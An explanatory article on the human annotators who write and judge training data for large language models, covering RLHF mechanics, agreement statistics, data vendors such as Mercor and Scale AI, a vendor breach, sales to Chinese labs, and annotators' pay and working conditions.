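# Human annotators who train and evaluate frontier AI models, and how they communicate with researchers

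## What annotators produce and how models learn from it

Companies that develop large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pay people called annotators to write and judge some of the material their models learn from. Research papers also call them labelers, raters or crowdworkers, and companies that recruit doctors or lawyers for the work tend to call them experts. An annotator may write the answer a chatbot should have given, pick the better of two answers, or look for questions that a model gets wrong. Anything an annotator returns is called a label, even if it is several pages long. Most annotators work for vendors, which are outside companies that recruit them, manage their work and sell the resulting data to the developer.

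A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, which needs little annotation. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* explains that the paid work comes afterwards, when developers fine-tune the model because continuing a web page is a different task from helping a user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn a model that continues text into one that helps users. The result was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

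The researchers who decide how a model should behave produce few of the labels themselves. They write guidelines that tell annotators how to do the task and decide hard cases, and the annotators apply them to thousands of examples, most of which the researchers will never read. The model then learns from the annotators' understanding of the guidelines. It is hard to say how much harm results when the two groups cannot talk to each other, partly because people mean several different things by a good label.

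### The kinds of work

In a written demonstration, the annotator gets a prompt and writes the answer. Ouyang and colleagues give the example prompt "Write a story about a wise frog". The annotator writes the story, and the developer trains the model to produce similar text. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts this way. Demonstrations have since become more elaborate. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next* (2026), an article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Some of them write a "golden output", the ideal answer to a difficult request. Others write out every step they took to reach it, worded as a chatbot's reasoning. A television writer who had lost work to ChatGPT accepted an offer to write an entire science-fiction screenplay for an AI company.

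To demonstrate a task, somebody has to be able to do it well. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to do better than the demonstrator. Judging how well a task was done is easier than doing it, and does not require near-perfect skill at the task.

A preference comparison is a label that records which of two or more outputs is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare short summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The poster's own summary mentions a three-year relationship and asks what to bring. A model's summary leaves out the relationship but mentions the cycling, the poster's nerves and the request for tips. An annotator has to decide which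 summary would better serve a reader who never sees the post. Annotators recorded their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. Before they saw the post, they also wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because this exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer to one task. Suppose a user describes chest pain and asks what to do. A doctor's rubric might award most of the points for telling the user to seek emergency care and a few for asking about other symptoms, and deduct points for naming a drug dose. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing the bar exam for lawyers. Dzieza describes a project in which each task took several hours and consisted of a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed checklist. Other workers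 then reviewed the result.

In adversarial testing, the annotator tries to make the model fail. Safety testers may try to coax a chatbot into giving harmful advice. Capability testers look for what vendors call "stumpers", requests the model cannot yet handle. One of Dzieza's interviewees looked for stumpers by asking models to build inventory-management dashboards. She found it hard because models fail at unexpected tasks. A model may solve advanced physics problems and still recommend a transfer between train lines that do not connect.

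Annotators also grade finished models. On the InstructGPT project, they scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up facts or ignored a constraint in the instruction. The main result of the InstructGPT paper was that annotators preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Labels of this kind don't have to be used for training, but they can determine which model a developer believes is better.

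### How a comparison becomes a training signal

Training on a demonstration is straightforward: the developer adjusts the model so that the annotator's text becomes more probable. A comparison contains no text to imitate. It records that one answer beat another, and usually gives no reason. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by way of a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, r(x, y). The aim is for the number to be higher where annotators would like the answer more. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this loss:

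−log σ(r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to the difference between the two scores gives the reward model's estimated probability that an annotator would choose the first answer. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high, and large when the reward model scores the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one.

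If both answers get the same score, the estimated probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is ahead by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is behind by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs that the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the annotator, and very little for pairs it already ranks the same way by a wide margin. The formula is the same whether or not the annotator chose well, so a mistaken label changes the scores just as a correct one does.

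The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it, and a reward of 3 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The researchers also saved labour by asking annotators for rankings. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. These pairs overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were separate evidence, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging the loss over them.

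In the last step the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts here and no human labels at all. A comparatively small set of judgements thus steers the model on a great deal of text that no annotator has seen. This is risky, because the language model can drift towards kinds of answer that the reward model never learned to score. Both OpenAI projects therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point:

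reward = r(x, y) − β log[π_new(y given x) / π_start(y given x)]

Here π is the probability that each version of the language model gives to the answer, and β sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

Reward models predicted the preferences of new annotators fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

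When annotators write a rubric, another model can act as judge, checking an answer against each criterion and adding up the points. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 1 and an answer meets the first two, it earns 8 points out of 9, or 0.89, and training uses this number in place of the reward model's score. Unlike a bare choice between two answers, a rubric also records the annotator's reasons, so researchers can read and challenge them.

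### What counts as a good label

Most of the work described above has no answer key, and annotators often have to guess what is wanted. On the InstructGPT project, they had to infer what the writer of a prompt wanted and skip prompts that were too unclear. In such work, "quality" can mean any of four things, and a batch of labels can be good in one sense and bad in another.

One meaning of a correct label is that it agrees with the researcher's judgement. Stiennon and colleagues said they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, and hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. The right label then depends on what the researcher wants at the time. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Annotators could therefore correctly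 favour a useful answer to a dangerous request in training and mark it down in evaluation. An annotator who missed the change would have produced wrong labels even while working carefully and consistently.

Agreement among annotators can be measured without taking up researchers' time. In the InstructGPT project, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, whom OpenAI hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group's higher figure is a reason not to treat this kind of agreement as a measure of skill, though it doesn't show that screening made people worse. Annotators can agree because they share a misreading of the guidelines or a bias toward long answers.

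Annotators may like a fluent summary that contains an invented detail if they do not check it against the source. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators score accuracy separately from overall quality, and capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if a summary included anything the original post did not mention.

Finally, a label can be good because a model learns something from it. Developers are ultimately paying for this quality, which does not always accompany the other three. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the annotators who agreed less well, their reward model did not improve. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the rest, but still worth keeping. Conversely, a model learns little from a flawless rubric for a task it already does perfectly. That would explain why, as Dzieza reports, AI companies sometimes want rubrics only for prompts their model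 fails on.

### Agreement rates and the role of chance

Much of the published evidence on label quality is an agreement rate, the share of jointly labelled items to which two people or groups gave the same label. The rate is easy to misread because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two people guessing at random agree, on average, on half the items when there are two options and on a quarter when there are four.

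Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A chance-corrected agreement score rescales the raw agreement rate so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Random guesses match more often when there are fewer options, so the same raw rate gives a lower score. If two annotators agree on 60% of items, they score (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.47, on a four-way choice, but (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.20, on a two-way choice.

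Stiennon and colleagues reported that their annotators agreed with each other on 72% of two-way comparisons in the training data, and noted that a random labeler would score 50%. Corrected for chance, the same agreement is 0.44, which sounds much worse, but the labels were good enough to train a model whose summaries people preferred to the human-written originals. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the task being difficult and subjective.

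The correction also rests on an assumption about how people guess. If both annotators pick the first answer 80% of the time out of habit, they will agree by chance on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an observed agreement of 72% gives a corrected score of only about 0.13. Anyone comparing agreement rates from two projects needs to know how many options the annotators had and, ideally, how often they used each one.

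### What AI feedback has taken over

Language models can also produce the labels used in training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested how well a model could replace human annotators in comparing answers. They gave the model instructions and two answers, and recorded the probability it assigned to each. They then repeated this with the answers in reverse order, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. They trained one system on these AI labels and another on human labels. Human evaluators liked the two systems equally well on summaries and helpful dialogue. On harmless dialogue, they judged 88% of answers harmless from the system trained on AI labels, and 76% from the one trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

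The models in that experiment were weak by the standards of late 2026, so the result probably understates what AI feedback can now do on such tasks. AI feedback also lets a researcher who has second thoughts about the guidelines rewrite the prompt and relabel everything without having to explain the change to anyone. In the experiment, though, human evaluators still decided which system was better.

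Automatic checks have taken over another part of the work, above all in programming, where running the code shows whether it does what it should. Few other occupations have such a test. Nobody can run a financial analysis to see if it is good, so AI companies, in Dzieza's account, pay professionals of all kinds to write down what good work looks like. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of feedback for training where no automatic check exists. Rubrics are also useful where there is an automatic check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, covers work that uses rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss.

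Models can write rubrics too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), researchers had OpenAI models draft 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. This avoided the cost of human rubric writers, but each rubric started from a reference answer that the researchers already trusted. According to JudgmentBench, much of the research in this area assumes that such rubrics are about as informative as ones written by experts.

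Developers and vendors have kept hiring experts. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) cited reports that OpenAI was using Juilliard music students to teach a model to compose, and former investment bankers to teach entry-level Wall Street work. In August 2026 The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) described start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. Less specialised work also continues. One former online tutor told Dzieza that he spends his time marking, to the millisecond, when people in audio clips start and stop speaking.

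People still do some of the older tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists data generated by other models among the training sources. One paragraph of its more than 200 pages covers what it calls crowd workers, whom Anthropic engages through "data work platforms" for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

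## How labs buy human data from vendors

A research team at an AI company, or lab, seldom deals with annotators directly. It usually orders data from a vendor, in some labs through a department that buys data for all teams. The vendor may then use a recruiter or subcontractor to find annotators. The finished labels come back through the same chain.

### The path of an order

Labs differ in who deals with the vendor. At OpenAI, according to The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, a central data team manages the vendors. At some other labs, individual teams or even researchers often make their own contracts, which can be worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A central team can track everything the lab buys, but the researcher's explanation of the task then has to pass through one more group of people. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an investigation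 of China's data trade, recommends that Chinese AI companies give their researchers control of the data budget.

A lab sends the vendor different materials depending on the kind of label it wants. For preference comparisons, it sends guidelines, prompts and pairs of model answers, and gets back a choice for each pair. For adversarial testing, the annotators need access to the model, which may not be public yet, and they return the conversations in which it failed. For demonstrations and rubrics, the lab may send only guidelines and a few examples, and it gets back documents that can run to many pages.

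Many orders are now for environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises a job and gets a score for each attempt. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) explains that if a lab wants its model to improve at medical diagnosis, for example, the vendor needs experts in the field to help it build the software the model will use, write the tasks and supply verifiers, which decide whether the model has completed a task. For one recent set of evaluations, Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco, assembled 256 professionals with nearly 13 years' experience on average, including former McKinsey consultants and Morgan Stanley bankers. They spent five to ten days building imaginary firms, with internal files and working software. Dagher cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a realistic copy of a workplace chat program like Slack costs around $300,000.

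After training on the data, the lab runs experiments to find what its model still cannot do, then orders more data to fill the gaps. Over several orders, the vendor's permanent staff can learn much about what the lab wants. The annotators who did the first job may have left by then, and nobody is required to tell them how their work turned out.

Annotators may know little about the project they are working on. Dzieza describes Katya, an unemployed content marketer who answered an advertisement from the company Crossing Hurdles. The link led her to Mercor, which eventually put her in a Slack channel with several hundred other people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and grading criteria. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Nobody told her whose model she was helping to train or what the project was for, and she had no way to ask the researchers. She liked the work,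 but the project stopped without warning two days after she started, and some days later a supervisor announced in the channel that it was over.

Subcontracting can make the chain even longer. Z Finance describes an order worth 5 million yuan, about $740,000, that passed through successive layers of subcontractors until the price for one item of data was between 1.5 and 3 yuan. At 3 yuan, about 44 cents, there is little money left to pay anyone to answer an annotator's question. The same article mentions higher prices for different products, with a record of a real user's behavior priced at 1,000 to 3,000 yuan and a complete record of a complicated office task at about 10,000 yuan. Because the products differ, the gap in price doesn't measure the subcontractors' profit.

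### Three ways to organise the annotators

A managed vendor sells finished labels. The lab describes what it needs, and the vendor recruits, trains and supervises the annotators and checks their work. Surge AI, a New York company, is an example. Contrary Research's *Surge AI*, a profile for investors, emphasises the company's strict attention to quality. Labs can hand over most of the management this way, but their researchers mainly hear from the vendor's project staff, who decide which of the annotators' questions to pass on.

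Other vendors started as recruiters. Mercor's founders set it up in 2023 to match engineers abroad with technology companies, using an AI interviewer. Dzieza reports that the company changed its business because so many AI developers asked it for professionals who could produce training data. Handshake had a job network for students and graduates, and Buteau writes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that the company is trying to convert it into a data business. Turing similarly drew on its base of technical workers. These suppliers give a lab access to people with scarce skills, whom its researchers could in principle instruct in person, as they would a consultant.

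The two kinds of vendor have grown alike. Mercor put managers between Katya and the client, and it now builds whole environments. According to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, vendors such as Scale AI at first hired contractors in poor countries for fairly simple jobs, but most of Mercor's competitors have since realised that labs need experts. Z Finance reports that Handshake has put about 800 experts on full-time contracts. If a vendor keeps full-time experts on the same client's work, they have more chance to learn the lab's requirements than people who come and go with each project.

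In the third arrangement, the lab runs the team itself, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. OpenAI found about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, but its researchers chose them with their own screening test and wrote the guidelines. With so few annotators, a researcher can answer questions directly and notice when several people misread the same instruction. A lab will find running the team itself much harder when it needs cardiologists one month and tax lawyers the next.

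Money is one reason for a lab to run its own team. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to a financial document that The Information obtained and that Zhidongxi's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (2026) summarises in Chinese. So of every $1 million a lab spends, roughly $670,000 reaches the people who do the work. A lab that hired them directly would save the rest, but it would have to recruit and manage them itself. Dagher quotes Epoch AI, which interviewed 18 people in the industry, as concluding that finding experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and controlling quality.

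### The main vendors in late 2026

By mid-2025, the leading labs were each spending roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, according to *AI Data Annotation Risks* (2025), a white paper by the American advocacy group ARI that takes the figure from Time magazine. Four American companies hold more than 75% of the market for specialised training data, according to an industry count cited by Dagher.

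Surge and Scale were the most prominent vendors in 2025. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, looks for recruits in places like MathOverflow, an online forum for professional mathematicians, according to Fortson's *The army of fact-checkers marking AI's homework* (2025). Scale was best known for labelling data for all the major AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Mercor has had the fastest publicly visible growth. Its chief executive, Foody, announced on November 10 in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised another $750 million. The following figures give an idea of the vendors' size, but they come from different dates and count different things.

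| Vendor | Figure | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | Revenue of about $1.2 billion | 2024 | Forbes, cited by Z Finance |
| Surge AI | More than 1 million people recruited | December 2025 | Fortson |
| Scale AI | Valuation of more than $29 billion | June 2025 | Axios |
| Mercor | Revenue of $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier | First half of 2026 | The Information, summarised by Zhidongxi |
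| Mercor | Valuation of $20 billion | November 2026 | Foody |
| Mercor | More than 5 million experts in its network | November 2026 | Foody |
| Mercor | About 30,000 professionals at work in a week | 2026 | Mercor, cited by Dzieza |
| Handshake AI | About 800 experts employed full time | November 2026 | Z Finance |

Counts of people are especially easy to misread. Mercor's network of five million experts is more than 160 times the size of its weekly workforce. Surge's million is also a count of people recruited. Neither number shows how many annotators a lab would have to keep informed on one project, which in Katya's case was several hundred.

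About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and younger labs such as Thinking Machines Lab. Mercor had good reason to respect these customers' wishes about secrecy, because they compete with each other and it depended on them for nearly all its income. It expects AI start-ups and large companies outside the field to bring in more revenue than the model developers by 2028, and the developers' share to fall below a third by 2030.

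Vendors have also become large users of AI. Dagher writes that they use models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, and Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running models as on employees' salaries. The salary figure probably excludes contractors, who together receive far more than the company's own staff could. An annotator's work may therefore pass through a model as well as a manager before a researcher sees it.

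### Why rivals left Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought a nonvoting 49% stake in Scale. Axios put the price at around $15 billion in cash, and later reports said $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on "superintelligence" and told employees that a few of them would come too, but he kept his seat on Scale's board. OODA Loop's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* reports that the deal troubled Scale's other customers because Meta might see how its rivals were developing their models. Even without voting shares, Meta could learn this from people who had handled those labs' orders and might now work for Meta, since a lab's orders show what it is trying to improve.

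Scale's customers reacted within days. Google, the largest, had planned to pay Scale $200 million in 2025, according to a Reuters figure cited in *Google may cut ties with Scale AI after Meta's $14.3B stake* (Çelebi, 2025). Reuters reported that Google now intended to leave and had already spoken to Scale's competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were also looking to pull back.

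It is less clear that Meta's purchase of a stake in Scale caused OpenAI to leave. OpenAI's chief financial officer first indicated that it would keep working with Scale, but a few days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing the work out. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) adds that Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs and that OpenAI had begun to reduce its reliance on the company before the purchase. The purchase may still have hastened OpenAI's departure.

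Surge was well placed to take over the work. In *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI*, Palazzolo and Weinberg called the deal an enormous opportunity for the company, which had overtaken Scale without any outside investors. Buteau argues that neutrality has since become part of what a vendor sells. Even if a vendor signs a confidentiality agreement, the lab cannot stop a competitor from buying the vendor later.

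That is one reason to spread orders over several vendors. If one of them is sold, hacked or overwhelmed with work, the others can continue, and none of them sees everything the lab is planning. Labs also want to find out which vendors are good. Anthropic has tried many start-ups, according to The Information, and because even a trial contract can be worth a great deal, a new vendor can quickly go from nothing to $10 million in annualised revenue. Some companies less than a year old have reached valuations of $2 billion to $2.5 billion, Z Finance reports.

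Observers disagree about how easily a lab can change vendors. According to The Information, these start-ups have little to protect them from competitors over the long term. Dagher thinks switching is too costly, because years of repeated orders have given a few vendors know-how that newcomers lack. The departures from Scale support The Information's view, since even a $200 million customer was prepared to leave. But Google turned to Scale's established rivals, which had their own know-how, so Dagher may still be right about newcomers. Dagher also wants the government to restrict sales of training data, and the case for restrictions is stronger if American vendors are hard to replace.

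Splitting orders among vendors makes communication harder. A researcher who works with five vendors has to explain the same guidelines to five sets of managers, and each may interpret them differently. If an annotator at one vendor finds a contradiction in the guidelines, annotators on the same task at other vendors will not hear of it unless the lab passes on the correction.

### The Mercor data breach

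In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect their software to language models, and used it to attack Mercor. Nolan (2026) reported on April 2, in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, that Mercor had confirmed a breach that might have exposed sensitive company and user data. The stolen material might also include the methods that labs use to train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A class action followed on behalf of more than 40,000 people.

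Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had affected its proprietary data, and said its users' data was safe, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach*, which cites an earlier Wired report. Anthropic also opened an investigation. The companies may have responded differently because they had different amounts at stake in projects already under way, though none has said so.

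Meta had still not returned to Mercor by July, according to Zhidongxi, but other labs evidently still thought they needed the company. Its revenue in the first half of the year exceeded its revenue for all of 2025, and its valuation doubled between October 2025 and November 2026.

The breach affected several competing labs because they all relied on the same company. To instruct annotators, a lab has to write down what it wants from its model, and a vendor has to store those instructions where hundreds of people can read them. A lab worried about leaks can share less with the vendor, but background that helps annotators decide hard cases, such as an explanation of what the last model got wrong, is also likely to interest competitors.

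### Sales to Chinese labs

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers, whose models compete with those of the vendors' American customers. Forbes reported on August 5, 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got this rough estimate from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on what executives at Tencent and ByteDance had told them about the size of the market. The figure covers data labelling in general, and Forbes gave no separate figure for environments.

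Known sales by individual vendors add up to only about a fifth of the estimated total. Mercor got about 2% of its revenue from Chinese labs in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue for the entire first half was $614 million, so its Chinese sales that quarter must have been below about $12 million, or less than $50 million at an annual rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, gets at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. Together that makes roughly $100 million a year, so either other vendors account for the rest or the estimate is too high.

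Some orders specify subjects, such as a request Tencent had prepared for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. In November, ChinaTalk named nine companies in connection with work for Chinese labs, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that the evidence varied by company and did not establish that all nine had sold environments. Data ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages suggesting a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, without identifying what the employee bought.

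Data of this kind can considerably improve a model. In a September guide, Mercor described how specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model. On a separate benchmark of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to 131. Mercor was advertising its own product, and the guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba.

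The dispute became public in early December. Kulikova's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026) summarises a Forbes report in which the founders of Scale and Micro1, another vendor, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Foody confirmed that Mercor had such customers, put their share at less than 1% of revenue, and denied that it was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. His critics founded companies that compete with Mercor for the same American contracts, so they gain if labs come to distrust it. Mercor seems to see China as a long-term market. It plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

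Dagher writes that almost no American law restricts such sales. A Justice Department programme already bars or limits the sale of Americans' personal data to China, but it exempts data that does not relate to an individual, which includes much of the training data now on sale. Dagher proposes extending the programme to training data made to a customer's specification. Vendors would have to establish who really owns each customer and what model the data is for. Dagher concedes that some data would still get through, but thinks the rule is worth having if it raises China's costs.

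A more immediate concern for American labs is that a vendor will sell a competitor something it learned to make for them. ChinaTalk reported that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standard datasets that a vendor can offer to several buyers. A lab can buy exclusive environments, but they cost four to five times as much as those a vendor may sell to others.

### What annotators may be told

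Annotators learn a lot about a lab's plans by doing the work. Guidelines describe how the lab wants its next model to behave, and a project that pays for prompts the model fails on shows annotators the model's weaknesses. The same person may work for one lab in March and its competitor in April, through the same vendor and perhaps without knowing it. So labs and vendors have an understandable reason to tell annotators as little as possible. Mercor's managers, for example, would refer only to "the client".

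Knowing which lab the work is for can change how an annotator labels. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how their models should behave, so an annotator who knew the client was one of them could look up its policy on, for example, medical advice. Otherwise, the annotator has only the guidelines and whatever the vendor's managers can add. A lab can make up for this by copying the relevant passages into the guidelines without revealing where they come from.

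It is harder for annotators to make up for not knowing a task's purpose. The InstructGPT annotators' priorities changed between training and evaluation, so they needed to know which stage a task was for to choose correctly between a useful answer and a safe one. A vendor could tell annotators this without naming the client or revealing anything valuable to a competitor. Nobody told Katya even the purpose of her first project, so the secrecy there went further than was needed to protect the client's name.

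Other questions are difficult to answer without revealing confidential information. Suppose the guidelines require annotators to mark down answers that ask the user a question before starting work, and an annotator wants to know whether this applies when the request is dangerously ambiguous. The researcher may have written the rule because the last version of the model kept interrupting people over trivial details. If the annotator knew that, they could work out the exception alone. But the explanation would also reveal a defect in an unreleased model to everybody on the project. If the lab has kept the explanation from the vendor too, the vendor's manager can only repeat the rule or guess.

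Vendors have their own commercial reason to limit contact between labs and annotators. About a third of what labs pay Mercor does not go to contractors, and a lab in regular contact with a good annotator might offer to hire that person directly. Staffing companies in other industries face the same risk and often address it in their contracts. A vendor could do the same and still let labs and annotators discuss the task, but keeping them apart is simpler.

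A lab that runs its own annotation team avoids this conflict, and its annotators know whose model they are working on. The lab can also let them discuss a defect without revealing it to a vendor that serves its competitors. But some contractors will leave for other labs, so a cautious lab may still withhold its plans from its annotators.

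## How annotators are recruited, paid and supervised

Vendors usually hire annotators as independent contractors, who have no legal right to overtime, sick pay or a next assignment. This lets a vendor sign up many more people than it needs and offer them work whenever a lab places an order. Katya, the content marketer who joined Mercor after AI took over much of her field, went through most stages of this system, from the advertisement to the sudden end of a project.

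### From advertisement to first task

Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* describes how Mercor recruited Katya. She answered a LinkedIn post advertising copywriting work from $45 an hour, but to apply she had to turn on her webcam and talk to Melvin, Mercor's AI interviewer. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply, looked the company up and did the interview. Melvin, which had a male voice and no face, asked specific questions about her résumé. After another few weeks, Mercor offered her a job on the condition that she sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

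AI interviews cost vendors very little, so vendors have no reason to interview only as many people as they can place. Mercor also pays referral bonuses of several hundred dollars, and some people advertise the company so persistently that several Reddit forums have banned any mention of it. Katya applied for dozens of projects and got three. Mercor explains in a notice on its site, *Writing Expert is no longer accepting applications*, that it keeps one listing open per field because new projects start at short notice. Applicants may therefore be joining a waiting list for work that no lab has ordered yet.

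Some applicants take a written test as well. Mercor's *Content Researcher* advertisement, for people in the United States and Canada, lists a 15-minute AI interview and a 45-minute assessment on rubric writing, although it gives the total application time as 20 to 30 minutes. Applicants can reuse a completed AI interview for any other role that requires the same step, according to Mercor's *Writing Expert* advertisement on the job site Mediabistro.

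Interviews of this kind can show that someone has written advertising copy, but not whether they would read a particular lab's guidelines as its researchers do. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of 52 people who commission data work, found that the improvised qualification tests they relied on also fell short, because the tests overlooked expertise the workers had. OpenAI's researchers avoided part of this problem on the InstructGPT project by screening annotators themselves.

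Training for a new project can be hurried. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it emailed her at 6:30 on a Sunday evening to offer a second, with an introductory video call 45 minutes after she signed. She judged conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them apparently practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam, and worked until she could not stay awake. askhoma's *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker's first-person account, describes a start with more support, in which five people stayed on a video call all day to help confused newcomers. The worker then consulted a "bible" of rules on how the chatbot should respond, graded a conversation from 1 to 5 and wrote a justification.

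### The task queue and the clock

Katya's second project didn't have enough tasks for everyone who wanted them. Managers announced in Slack that work would arrive in half an hour, and when it did, annotators rushed to claim it while a bar on the screen showed how much was left. When it ran out, they asked supervisors for more. Katya began leaving the dinner table when her phone sounded. This system gives most of the work to people who can start soonest and finish fastest, who are not necessarily the best at it.

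Mercor tracks annotators' hours with a program called Insightful. The program timed the work of the television writer Dzieza calls Chris in his article to the second and monitored everything he did on his computer. Mercor could deduct time classed as unproductive, and if Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Chris sometimes saw people post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right, and by the next day they were gone.

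Chris responded by switching Insightful off while he read the instructions. If he still went over the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid. Mercor's records would then have shown a task completed on time, and anyone using them to set the next target would have underestimated the work. Nor would the lab have learned from them that its guidelines took longer to read than anyone had allowed for.

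Vendors say they need monitoring software such as Insightful to record hours accurately and to stop annotators from having an AI do the work. But tight time targets make that cheating more tempting. One retail expert, whose target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, turned Insightful off and asked chatbots for help.

### Why projects stop without warning

Much of the instability comes from how labs order data in batches and test each one before ordering more. If a lab wants chemistry data, for example, the vendor recruits chemists for a first batch, then pauses the project while the lab checks how the data affects its model. The lab may next want a slightly different kind of data that takes longer to produce. The vendor has already quoted a price, so it cuts the chemists' pay or tells them to work faster. Or the lab may decide it wants only organic chemists,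 has enough data, or can get the data cheaper from another vendor.

Vendors often get little notice themselves. A senior employee at one vendor told Dzieza that labs keep vendors "in the dark" and that vendors inevitably do the same to annotators. When a purchase falls through, the vendor may have a thousand trained people with no work.

A project can also end because the model has improved. One annotator with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work writing rubrics for questions that models failed. Late in 2025 he found that the models could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language he tried. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and his colleagues had the same experience. When Dzieza interviewed him, he had been out of work for five months.

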